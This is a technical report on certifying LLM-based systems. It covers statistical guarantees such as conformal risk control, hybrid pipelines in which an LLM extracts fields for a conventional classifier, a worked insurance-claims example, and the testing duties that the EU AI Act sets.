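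Suppose the insurer will tolerate errors in at most 10 per cent of the letters that the sorter decides alone. It draws 1,000 letters at random, and investigators establish the right decision for each. The sorter gets 150 of them wrong. To obtain a score, the insurer runs each letter ten more times and counts how many runs agree with the sorter's original answer, a measure known as self-consistency. It then tries one threshold after another, beginning with the strictest, and calculates

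upper limit = observed error rate + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of accepted letters and δ is the tolerable risk of a false certificate, which the insurer sets at 0.10. The square root is a safety margin that follows from Hoeffding's inequality and holds for any distribution of errors.

| Runs that must agree | Letters accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
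| 10 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 9 or more | 650 | 20 | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| 8 or more | 750 | 36 | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| 7 or more | 820 | 58 | 7.1% | 11.3% |

The upper limit exceeds 10 per cent when seven agreeing runs are enough, so the insurer stops testing and requires eight. The sorter will decide about three quarters of the letters, and staff will decide the rest. Because the insurer tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it does not need a Bonferroni correction. The guarantee covers the average over all accepted letters, so the error rate could still be much higher for a small group, such as letters in Polish.

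If the insurer wanted an error rate of at most 5 per cent, even the strictest threshold would fail. The Hoeffding margin is so wide that 500 letters without an error would not be enough; the insurer would need about 600. But each of the sorter's answers is either right or wrong, so the insurer could instead use the binomial test from TÜV Austria's certificate. With the same δ, the first two thresholds would then pass at 5 per cent, and the sorter could decide 650 of the 1,000 letters. A system may therefore fail certification because the formula is cautious rather than because of a fault in the system.

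### When a strict target is out of reach

Sometimes no formula can help. If a system's error rate without a threshold is μ and the target is a lower rate α, the share of cases it must pass to a person is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the sorter, this is (0.15 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 5.6 per cent. Even if the score identified wrong answers perfectly, the insurer would have to remove 56 of the 1,000 letters, leaving 94 errors among the other 944. The sorter in the example passes on 25 per cent, partly because self-consistency is an imperfect sign of correctness and partly because of the safety margin.

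Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion weights on eight datasets, using up to six kinds of score. Each of the 179 available combinations was tested at four targets, from 5 to 20 per cent, for a total of 716 configurations. The Hoeffding formula certified 51 configurations, or 7 per cent. A formula that accounts for the variance of the errors certified 72, and a method based on betting against the hypothesis that the system is too unreliable certified 80, or 11 per cent.

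The main obstacle was the models' error rate. At a target error rate of 10 per cent, almost nothing passed except extracting data fields from simple documents, where the average error was 3 per cent. On the other datasets, the average ranged from 33 per cent for humanities exam questions to 80 per cent for a set of Google queries. To meet the 10 per cent target, a valid method would have to decline to answer at least 26 per cent of the exam questions and 78 per cent of the queries. Even with a target of 40 per cent, only 13 per cent of the question-answering combinations passed.

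These models are small and old by current standards, and better models would meet stricter targets. When Qwen2.5 models were tested on finding names in news articles, the error fell from 42 per cent for the smallest to 24 per cent for the largest. The formula for the minimum share still applies to any model, so the insurer can make a quick first check of whether the target is realistic by measuring μ on a sample of letters. The certificates that Kotte's procedure did issue were reliable on similar data. Over five random splits, only one of the 409 certificates from the betting method exceeded its target in the test.

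Self-consistency was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. On exam questions and name-finding tasks, scores based on token probabilities were little better than chance at separating good answers from bad. Self-consistency also suits an insurer that rents its LLM, because it needs only the replies, though the insurer has to pay for the additional runs.

### When future inputs differ from the calibration set

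The calculation, like TÜV Austria's test on a defined application domain, assumes that future letters come from the same distribution as the sample. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) call the formal condition exchangeability. They note that it often fails because companies calibrate on old data while users and their questions change.

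To test what happens when the condition fails, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10 per cent target in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the system accepted almost nothing. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed error also failed in 14 transfers. The models got 40 to 84 per cent of the new cases wrong, so the system could have met the target only by accepting answers for at most two-thirds of them.

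A stricter monitor, which accepts an answer only while the accumulated evidence supports the target, had no violations in the 16 transfers. But it needs the right answer for every case, including those where the system accepted its own answer. The insurer's staff already decide the letters the sorter passes on. If they also had to check all the letters it accepts, the sorter would save hardly any work.

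Lin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the reinsurer Munich Re propose a remedy that needs a batch of new prompts but not their answers. Their software turns old and new prompts into embeddings, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. It then produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability. On MMLU, these sets contained the right answer more reliably than the standard method's sets when the subjects changed. But weighting old cases, like monitoring inputs, cannot deal with a change in the right answers, for example if the insurer stops covering hail damage.

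### How the three guarantees compare

| | Scheme of Bena and colleagues | VALID | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property certified | Any property for which the authority can define checks, such as security or readability | A low probability for each listed off-topic text, whatever the prompt | A maximum average error among accepted answers, at a stated confidence |
| Main assumptions | The authority has chosen suitable checks and listed the acceptable behaviours | The guide gives off-topic texts very low probabilities | Future cases resemble a random calibration sample, and its answers are correct |
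| Access to the LLM's probabilities | Not needed | Needed for every draft answer | Needed for some scores, but not for self-consistency |
| What voids the certificate | Not yet settled | A change to the guide, k or T, or incorrect probabilities from the LLM's supplier | A change in the inputs, the right answers or the configuration |

Conformal risk control is the closest of the three to TÜV Austria's method, since both use a random sample, a threshold for errors and a statistical test. But in conformal risk control, the sample also changes the product, because it determines which cases the system may decide alone. A mediocre sorter can therefore get a certificate that covers only the easy letters, and the certificate should state what share of letters that is. As with any test result, the insurer would have to repeat the calibration if the configuration changed.

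The insurer could use conformal risk control for the choice between "pay" and "investigate" and VALID for the letters to claimants, if the LLM's supplier provides the probabilities. An authority could then include checks of both in a hypergraph. The accuracy of the letters would remain the hardest part to certify. Conformal risk control could cover it only if somebody marked each letter in the calibration set as right or wrong. If the insurer used an LLM judge for this, the guarantee would apply to the judge's verdicts rather than to whether the letters were right.

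## A conventional model whose inputs are prepared by a language model

The insurer can make its LLM easier to test by using it to extract data from letters instead of judging claims or writing to claimants. The LLM reads each letter and fills in the twelve fields that the conventional classifier needs, such as the sum claimed and the number of earlier claims. The classifier then chooses between "pay" and "investigate". In such a hybrid system, the LLM still receives free text, but it returns a short list of values that a program can compare with the correct ones.

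*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) tried this design on insurance data. GPT-4o mini extracted the injuries and their cause from claim descriptions, and a conventional model predicted each claim's cost from these fields and other data such as age and wages. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes the alternative, having staff read and code every file, as slow and inconsistent between reviewers.

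There is also evidence for having a conventional program calculate the score. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested eleven LLMs on artificial patient cases. The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly but were only moderately accurate at assigning patients to risk categories. When a conventional program calculated the score from the extracted values, the results improved for all eleven. But real files may be harder to read than artificial cases. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, which automated a surgical risk score, identifies false values from extraction errors as a critical safety limitation.

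### One appendicitis model with four sets of inputs

In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) measured both the extraction errors and their effect on HIVE, a conventional model that estimates the probability of appendicitis in patients with acute abdominal pain. HIVE uses vital signs and intake data from the hospital's records, plus 16 signs and symptoms that doctors describe in free text.

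Two of the researchers coded 16 fields in each of 336 reports from a Dutch hospital, and the team trained HIVE on 268 of these cases. They then ran the trained model four times on the remaining 68 patients, changing only the source of the coded fields. Two emergency physicians each coded the fields once, and the open model Qwen2.5 14B coded them twice, once with a minimal prompt and once with an optimised one.

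The table gives the results. AUROC is the probability that HIVE gives a randomly chosen patient with appendicitis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Who coded the fields | Extraction accuracy (236 reports) | AUROC of HIVE (68 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, minimal prompt | 91.0% | 0.871 |
| LLM, optimised prompt | 92.9% | 0.911 |
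| Physician 1 | 96.1% | 0.917 |
| Physician 2 | 95.1% | 0.924 |

The optimised prompt explained abbreviations, for example that "N+" means the patient has nausea. This raised the LLM's accuracy on nausea from 82 to 94 per cent, above the first physician's 89 per cent. Overall, extraction accuracy rose by two percentage points and AUROC rose by 0.04. But HIVE did slightly better with the second physician's fields than with the first's, even though the second physician made more coding errors. The number of errors alone does not determine how well the downstream model will do, because some fields matter more than others.

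The sample is too small to rank the last three results. With 68 patients, about half of whom had appendicitis, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.91 is about 0.07 either way, by a standard approximation. Schipper and colleagues report margins of less than 0.02. Comparing the coders on the same patients is more precise than comparing separate groups, but a difference of 0.006 or 0.013 could still easily be due to chance.

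AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If the LLM's errors raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but more patients would exceed the hospital's alarm threshold. A certifier would need the error rates at that threshold, measured on a random sample of the patients the hospital meant to use the system on. Half of the patients in this study had appendicitis, probably a far higher proportion than among all emergency patients with abdominal pain.

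### How extraction errors reach the score

A single wrong field can reverse a decision, although the EU AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. Suppose the insurer's classifier treats an accident in the first 30 days of a policy as suspicious. If the LLM records an accident on day 33 as day 23, the claim may go to an investigator, whereas recording day 200 as day 210 would change nothing. One misreading can also affect several fields. An LLM that confuses the claimant with the other driver may get the age of the car, the sum claimed and the number of earlier claims wrong.

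The LLM can also fill in a value that the text doesn't give. In the appendicitis study, only 19 per cent of the reports described how the pain began. The prompt told the LLM to answer "not reported" unless the text explicitly described the onset as acute or gradual. Even with the optimised prompt, its accuracy on this field was 67 per cent, compared with 96 and 98 per cent for the physicians. Schipper and colleagues scored "acute" and "gradual" as separate yes-or-no questions, and the LLM wrongly chose each about 35 per cent of the time on average. This suggests that it supplied an onset for roughly 70 per cent of the reports that gave none. HIVE still performed well, probably because it also had 15 other fields and the vital signs.

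Missing values cause a different problem, because the meaning of an empty field depends on how people filled in the training data. In the appendicitis study, the rule was to enter "no" if the report did not mention nausea, but "not reported" if it did not mention the onset of pain. Suppose the insurer's staff left "earlier claims" empty for new customers. The classifier would have learned to treat an empty field as a sign of a new customer. If the LLM leaves the field empty whenever it cannot find the number, a long-standing customer with five earlier claims may get a new customer's score.

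A hybrid system can also break the assumption that training, test and live data come from the same distribution. This can happen even if claimants' letters do not change, because the LLM codes them differently from the staff who coded the training data. Their coding may differ even if they make the same number of mistakes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared an LLM with a human coder on ultrasound reports. The LLM was 97.3 per cent accurate on dates and 92.7 per cent on numbers, but worse on descriptive fields. The human coder rarely misunderstood a report and mainly made data-entry mistakes, such as failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields.

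Some systems tolerate extraction errors well. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a study of predicting the course of dementia, an audit of 600 clinical notes found only 11 extraction errors, which had no consistent direction. The predictions stayed stable even with far more errors. Random mistakes in a few of many overlapping fields may do little harm, but an LLM that always writes "0" when a letter does not mention earlier claims shifts many scores in the same direction.

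### From 188 correct answers to 183

Suppose the insurer's classifier is right on 94 per cent of claims when the fields are correct. The LLM miscodes 5 per cent of the letters, and on those the classifier is right only 47 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the whole system is

A = (1 − e) × a + e × b = 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.47 = 0.9165, or 91.65 per cent

Here e is the share of miscoded letters, a is the classifier's accuracy on correctly coded letters and b is its accuracy on miscoded ones. In a test of 200 letters, the hybrid system would get about 183 right instead of the classifier's 188, which was just enough to pass TÜV Austria's binomial test against an accuracy requirement of 0.90. A system with a true accuracy of 0.90 would get 183 or more right with a probability of 0.285, which is above the limit of 0.05, so the hybrid system would fail.

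The hybrid system's true accuracy is still above 0.90, but a test of 200 letters would show this only about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for the classifier with correct fields. The insurer would need to test about 1,900 letters to give the hybrid system an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the LLM miscoded more than 8.5 per cent of letters, the true accuracy would fall below 0.90 and a larger sample would not help.

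The 5 per cent error rate applies to whole letters, so it is harder to achieve than it sounds. Each letter has twelve fields, and if errors in them are independent, each field must be right 99.6 per cent of the time for 95 per cent of letters to be error-free. With 99 per cent accuracy per field, 11 per cent of letters would contain at least one error. If those errors did as much damage as in the example, the system's accuracy would fall to 88.7 per cent. An LLM supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 99 per cent extraction accuracy for a component that makes the whole system fail.

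The formula also holds only if the miscoded letters are otherwise no harder to classify than the rest. But a confusing letter may describe an unusual claim that the classifier would have misjudged even with the right fields. The LLM's errors would then cause fewer additional misjudgments than calculated. Results for the two components can give an estimate of the whole system's performance, but they cannot replace a test of the whole system.

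The average can also hide a group that gets much worse results. Suppose all the miscoded letters come from a tenth of the claimants, perhaps those who write in Polish. The LLM then miscodes half of this group's letters, and the system's accuracy for them is

0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.705, or 70.5 per cent

Accuracy for everyone else is still 94 per cent, and overall accuracy is still 91.65 per cent. A fairness test of the classifier alone would show no problem, because the classifier is equally accurate for both groups when its input fields are correct. The test of 200 letters would include only about 20 from this group. If the system got 14 of them right, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 46 to 88 per cent. With 200 letters from the group, the margin would be about 6 points either way, so the insurer should draw a separate sample for any group whose letters the LLM may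 read less accurately.

The way people write can cause such differences even within one hospital. *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025) had two small LLMs extract patients' ages from the notes of three doctors. The largest average error was Gemma 7B's, at about nine months on one doctor's notes, more than five times the largest average error of a rule-based program. An error of that size rarely matters for an adult but could for a baby.

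### Valid format, wrong value

Many LLM suppliers can force a reply to match a schema, which specifies the fields and the type of value each may contain. This prevents a missing bracket or a word where the classifier needs a number. But a format check can only reject values that the schema does not permit. If a claimant has had three earlier claims and the LLM writes 0, the value passes. In a yes-or-no field, the schema permits both answers, so the check cannot detect a wrong one.

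*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured format and content separately for 21 models. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's replies matched the schema 99.97 per cent of the time, but only 82.5 per cent of its values were correct and 48.6 per cent of its replies were entirely correct. In one meeting transcript, the target age for a product was 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35". When the supplier's software enforced the schema for three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

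The scoring was strict, so an answer of "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American". With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7 per cent. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning off or at a minimum, and one of the models tested was their own company's extraction model. Still, *ExtractBench* (2026) found an even larger gap on one type of document, where 90 per cent of replies were valid but only 12.5 per cent passed the content test.

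Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, show how much different checks can add. Their system extracts fields from Korean neurologists' notes on patients with suspected stroke, and a conventional model uses the fields to predict whether a patient will be disabled or dead three months later. The LLM was Llama 3 8B, which the researchers had trained further on 450 coded records. They measured the accuracy of the fields after each check:

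| Stage | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|
| The LLM's first answers | 64.9% |
| After format and range rules | 74.8% |
| After comparison with the source text | 86.0% |
| After human review | 97.0% |

The rules required, for example, that a stroke severity score be a whole number from 0 to 42. They corrected many formal errors, but the average error in this score fell only from 2.0 to 1.8 points. A range rule can't detect that the LLM wrote 5 when the true score is 3, because both values are within the range. In the next stage, software retrieved the three most relevant passages from the note for each value and prompted the LLM to confirm or correct it. The average error then fell to 1.1 points.

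Two clinicians reviewed 289 of the 1,166 records, including every record that the software had flagged as doubtful. Of the errors they found, 45 per cent came from ambiguous descriptions, 28 per cent from expressions of time and 18 per cent from abbreviations, while the other 9 per cent were entirely invented. The abbreviation "CA", for instance, could mean cancer or cardiac arrest, and either reading produces a valid entry.

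The last step in the table is hard to explain by review alone. The clinicians found errors in 76 of 1,166 records, and correcting them can raise accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, but the reported rise is 11. Some of the rise may come from further training, since the researchers also used the corrections to improve the LLM. The best outcome model reached an AUROC of 0.816 with the extracted fields. Kim and colleagues did not run it on fields coded entirely by people, so the effect of the remaining errors on the AUROC is unknown.

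A check has to use information beyond the schema to catch plausible wrong values. Ordinary software can compare fields and reject, for example, an accident date from before the car was built. *Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence* recommends making the LLM cite the passage that supports each value. A program can then confirm that the passage appears in the letter. This catches some invented values, but not cases where the LLM quotes the right passage but takes the wrong value from it. The insurer could also use a conformal threshold to decide which uncertain fields to send to staff.

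### The order of the tests

IMDA recommends testing the whole application before its components. That order suits an outside tester who receives a finished product, but a developer still building a hybrid system has a reason to test the components first. The insurer, for example, can look for faults in the components with letters it has already used and save the new ones for the final test.

IMDA describes two ways to test a component: run it alone, or remove it and see how the whole system changes. The claims classifier cannot run without its fields, but the insurer can replace the LLM's fields with human-coded ones, as Schipper and colleagues did. The full plan has six steps:

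1. Compare the LLM's fields with careful human coding. Count errors for each field and for whole letters, and list wrong, invented and missing values separately.
2. Run the classifier on the correct fields. In the example, it is right 94 per cent of the time.
3. Run the same classifier on the LLM's fields for the same letters. The result is 91.65 per cent, so the LLM's errors cost 2.35 points.
4. Run the whole system on a new random sample of raw letters, including scans, attachments and letters that the software fails to process. This result decides whether the system meets its requirement.
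5. Break down the results by group, with additional letters where a group is small.
6. Repeat the tests after any change to the LLM or the prompt.

Step 1 needs a reliable reference, and routine human coding may not be reliable enough. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5 per cent of a hospital's routine entries did not match the values that reviewers later established. An LLM that made no mistakes would appear wrong on about 7.5 per cent of entries if it were measured against such data. Two people should therefore code each letter independently and resolve their differences.

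Step 4 does not have this weakness. The right answer is whether the claim was sound or fraudulent, and investigators establish that from the whole case rather than from the twelve fields. The test therefore remains valid even if the correct values of some fields are unknown.

Using the same letters in steps 2 and 3 lets the insurer trace individual failures. If the classifier judges a letter correctly with human-coded fields but wrongly with the LLM's fields, the insurer can look for the cause in the fields that differ. The classifier will judge some other letters correctly only with the LLM's fields, because the LLM's error happens to cancel out one of the classifier's. The insurer should not rely on these correct results, since they may disappear when either component improves.

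Step 6 matters because a change outside the insurer's program can alter the fields. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a new model version, prompt or document collection can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. In the appendicitis study, rewriting the prompt alone raised HIVE's AUROC from 0.871 to 0.911.

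Different LLMs can also make very different kinds of mistake. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several open models found patients' other illnesses in a Canadian hospital's records. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, found 97 per cent of the illnesses that patients had, but only about 40 per cent of the illnesses it reported were real. If a hospital switched to this LLM from one with fewer false positives, its risk model would start receiving reports of many illnesses that patients did not have.

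### What ordinary software tests still cover

Much of a hybrid system is ordinary code, which programmers have long known how to test. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an LLM application into three layers. The system shell connects the LLM to the outside world, the prompt orchestration layer assembles what the LLM will read, and the inference core is the LLM and its settings. From the shell to the core, behaviour becomes less predictable and testing becomes harder and more expensive.

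In the claims sorter, the shell includes the programs that turn a scanned letter into text, convert the LLM's reply into twelve numbers and pass them to the classifier. Established tests work well here:

- A unit test checks one function, for example whether the converter turns "1.450,00 €" into 1450 and not 1.45.
- An interface test checks what happens when the LLM supplier's server does not answer. The program should try again or alert someone, and must not send the classifier twelve zeros.
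- An integration test checks that the parts work together, for example that the sum claimed does not end up in the field for the age of the car.
- A stress test checks whether the system can process thousands of letters on the day after a hailstorm.

Ordinary tests cover only part of the orchestration layer. A program can verify that the prompt contains the whole letter and the current instructions, but the insurer can only measure how often those instructions lead the LLM to the right values by running many letters. The inference core also requires this kind of statistical testing. The classifier comes after all three layers, and the insurer can test it like any other conventional model.

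The LLM's output is at least easier to mark in a hybrid system than in one that writes free text. A letter about an accident on day 33 has one correct value in that field, so a simple program can mark the answer and the insurer needs no LLM judge. The insurer still has to measure the error rate over many letters, because one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct.

The three layers are a conceptual scheme, and Ma and colleagues do not measure how many faults each kind of test would catch. They warn that many faults arise when errors pass from one layer to another. For example, the program that reads scanned letters might drop the second page, on which the claimant lists three earlier claims. The orchestration layer then builds the prompt correctly from the incomplete letter, the LLM writes 0 for the number of earlier claims, and the classifier works as designed but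 receives the wrong number. Testing the LLM with complete letters would not reveal the fault, but the end-to-end test can if it begins with the scans.

### Comparison with conventional preprocessing

Inputs to conventional models have always needed some preparation. Before LLMs, the insurer might have used a rule-based program that looked for a number after the words "earlier claims". The program always gives the same result for the same letter, and an engineer can read its rules. When it finds no match, it usually leaves the field empty. An LLM can also interpret a sentence such as "this is the third time someone has hit my car", but it may fill in a number when the letter gives none.

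Rules can be very accurate for information with a regular form, such as a patient's age, but they do worse when wording varies. Schipper and colleagues note that older methods based on word counts often miss negation, so they may count "no fever" as a report of fever. Kim and colleagues cite comparisons in which rule-based systems lost more performance than LLMs when documentation styles differed. The insurer can also combine the two, using rules for dates and policy numbers and the LLM for the claimant's account of the accident.

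An LLM can be as stable as a set of rules. Both medical studies used open models on the researchers' own computers, where no supplier could replace them. Schipper and colleagues chose models small enough for a laptop and ran them at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness. If the insurer did the same and fixed the prompt, a certifier could treat the LLM, the surrounding software and the classifier as one model that takes a letter and returns "pay" or "investigate". The certifier could then test this combined model with TÜV Austria's method of random sampling, as long as the insurer can define the population of letters.

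A certificate for the classifier alone would not cover its use with inputs prepared by an LLM, because the test results hold only for fields from the same source as those in the test. If staff coded the test data, the certificate's definition of the application domain should include that condition. An insurer that later has an LLM do the coding is then using the classifier outside that domain.

### Retraining the classifier on the LLM's fields

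The insurer could remove the mismatch by having the LLM code the old letters too and training the classifier on the result. The classifier would then learn how the LLM's values relate to fraud. Suppose that 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent when the letter states that there were no earlier claims, and 12 per cent when the letter does not mention the subject. If the LLM writes 0 in both cases and the two are equally common, 7 per cent of the claims with a 0 are fraudulent. A classifier trained on human-coded fields would estimate the risk for all of them at 2 per cent. Retraining would correct the estimate to 7 per cent.

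Retraining can compensate for such an error only if the LLM makes it at a steady rate, and it cannot restore the lost information. The retrained classifier still cannot tell the 2 per cent claims from the 12 per cent claims, because both have the same value. If the LLM entered 0 for only some of the letters that do not mention earlier claims and left the field empty for the rest, an empty field would identify some of the 12 per cent claims. But the risk of a claim with a 0 would then depend on how often the LLM wrongly entered 0, and the classifier's estimate would be wrong whenever that rate changed.

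Models trained on an LLM's fields can still do well. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) added information from clinical notes to a model that predicts patients' outcomes. Without the notes, the average AUROC was 0.691. It rose to 0.771 with fields that clinicians had designed and coded, and to 0.761 with fields that a group of LLMs had designed and filled in without human help. When an LLM followed the clinicians' written instructions, the average AUROC was 0.732. Standard deviations across repeated runs ranged from 0.036 to 0.079, so the small gap between the two best methods may be due to chance.

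The LLM must not see the outcome while it codes the old files. An insurer's archive may contain the investigator's final report next to the claimant's letter. If the LLM reads both, it may fill in fields to fit the known result, and the classifier will perform much better in the test than it can on new letters. Kim and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by keeping the outcomes out of the LLM's training.

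Retraining also ties the classifier to one version of the LLM. Suppose the supplier releases a better version that correctly leaves the field empty when a letter does not mention earlier claims. A 0 now indicates a risk of 2 per cent again, but the retrained classifier still uses 7 per cent, and its training data contained no empty fields. The system may therefore make more mistakes even though the LLM is more accurate. The insurer would have to code the archive again with the new version, retrain the classifier and repeat the tests.

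A classifier trained on careful human coding depends less on a particular LLM, because every new version should produce the same values, those that a competent person would enter. The insurer would still need to test each version, but it could keep the classifier. This is probably the better choice for an insurer that rents its LLM and cannot control when the supplier retires a version. Retraining is more attractive if the insurer runs an open model that it can keep for years.

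## The European Union's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to test a system depends mainly on its purpose. The insurer's claims sorter would probably not be subject to the strictest duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not the handling of motor claims. A tool that screens job applicants is on the list, whether it contains an LLM or a conventional model. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and offers it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties.

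### A second set of rules for general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview its research service updated in October 2026, the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. It followed the method of European product law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. It had no separate rules for models that customers could use for thousands of purposes.

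OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models". The final Act, published on 12 July 2024, is closer to the Parliament's proposal. It kept the rules for systems and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The LLM inside a CV-screening tool therefore falls under the model rules, while the tool itself falls under the system rules.

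The provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and must tell companies that build on it what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

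A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of its commitments, under which a company must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. These are management rules, like those in ISO/IEC 42001. The Code's evaluations concern dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a supplier could follow the whole Code without measuring how well its model judges job applicants.

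### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which other EU law already requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. It may also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

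The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give more detail. Bollard, King and colleagues point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that the Commission should have published guidelines by 2 February 2026. The draft came out only on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published that version yet. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

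Suppose a supplier develops one LLM, offers it to the public as a chatbot and rents it to other companies. The supplier's legal position will differ between the chatbot, a tool that uses the LLM to screen CVs, and a program that uses it only to turn CVs into structured data.

### The LLM as a general chatbot

A chatbot that helps people with recipes, letters and homework is not on the list of high-risk uses. Its provider's main duties are to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine and that software can recognise the output as artificial.

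The European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the same use. Two suppliers could therefore have different legal duties for identical chatbots. For example, one might advertise its chatbot "for every task in your company" and show a personnel manager comparing applicants, while the other excludes the assessment of applicants and every other listed high-risk use in all its materials.

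The first supplier would have to test its chatbot for a purpose that includes recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. No single population of inputs covers all three, and an error rate acceptable for one may be unacceptable for another. The supplier would probably find it easier to rewrite its advertising than to run the tests. Rewriting the advertising would not make the chatbot more accurate or stop customers from asking it about applicants.

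### The LLM as a CV-screening tool

A small software firm rents the LLM and builds a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives each applicant a score. This is clearly a high-risk use. The European Commission considers a tool to be evaluating candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The recruiter's involvement may matter when a provider claims an exemption, but it does not by itself take the tool off the list of high-risk uses.

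The firm must then meet the high-risk requirements. Three articles matter most for testing:

- **Article 9** requires risk management throughout the system's life. The firm must test the tool before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose.
- **Article 10** requires test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and statistically appropriate for the people on whom customers will use the tool.
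- **Article 15** requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm must state the level of accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions.

The firm might define accuracy as the share of applications on which the tool agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters about whom to invite. Suppose it sets a threshold of 90 per cent and the tool agrees with the panel on 94 of 100 applications. This would fail TÜV Austria's statistical test because the sample is too small. But neither Article 9 nor Article 15 prescribes a significance test or a sample size, so the firm could probably treat its threshold as met and advertise an accuracy of 94 per cent.

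The panel may also share the prejudices of the recruiters whose work the tool replaces, so the firm needs to compare results between groups of applicants. It may need data on ethnic origin or disability to do this, which European data protection law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias if artificial or anonymised data is not sufficient. The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and must not give other parties access to it. The restriction on access could make it difficult to hire an outside laboratory for the test.

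The firm must also decide how the rules on training data apply to a model that it did not train. Under Article 10, developers who use no training techniques need to meet the data requirements only for their test sets. A firm that only writes instructions for a rented LLM could argue that this exemption covers it. An authority could reply that somebody trained the LLM, and that its training data may be the source of any bias.

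### Who assesses conformity

Before release, the firm must show that the tool meets the requirements. Under Article 43, the firm does this itself by checking its quality management system, examining its technical documentation, and confirming that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Because no outside body has to examine the tool or test it on CVs, this process is a declaration rather than a certification in ISO's terminology.

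Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Providers of biometric systems can usually do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission may adopt instead. For AI in regulated products, providers follow the assessment procedure in the law that covers the product.

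The amended Act also lists the specialisms for which a notified body can apply. Conventional machine learning has separate codes for structured data, for signals and audio, for text, and for images and video. Generative AI, including all systems built on general-purpose models, has a single code. The legislators evidently accepted that testing such systems takes different skills. However, the codes do not prescribe a method, and they have no effect on the CV tool, because no notified body is involved.

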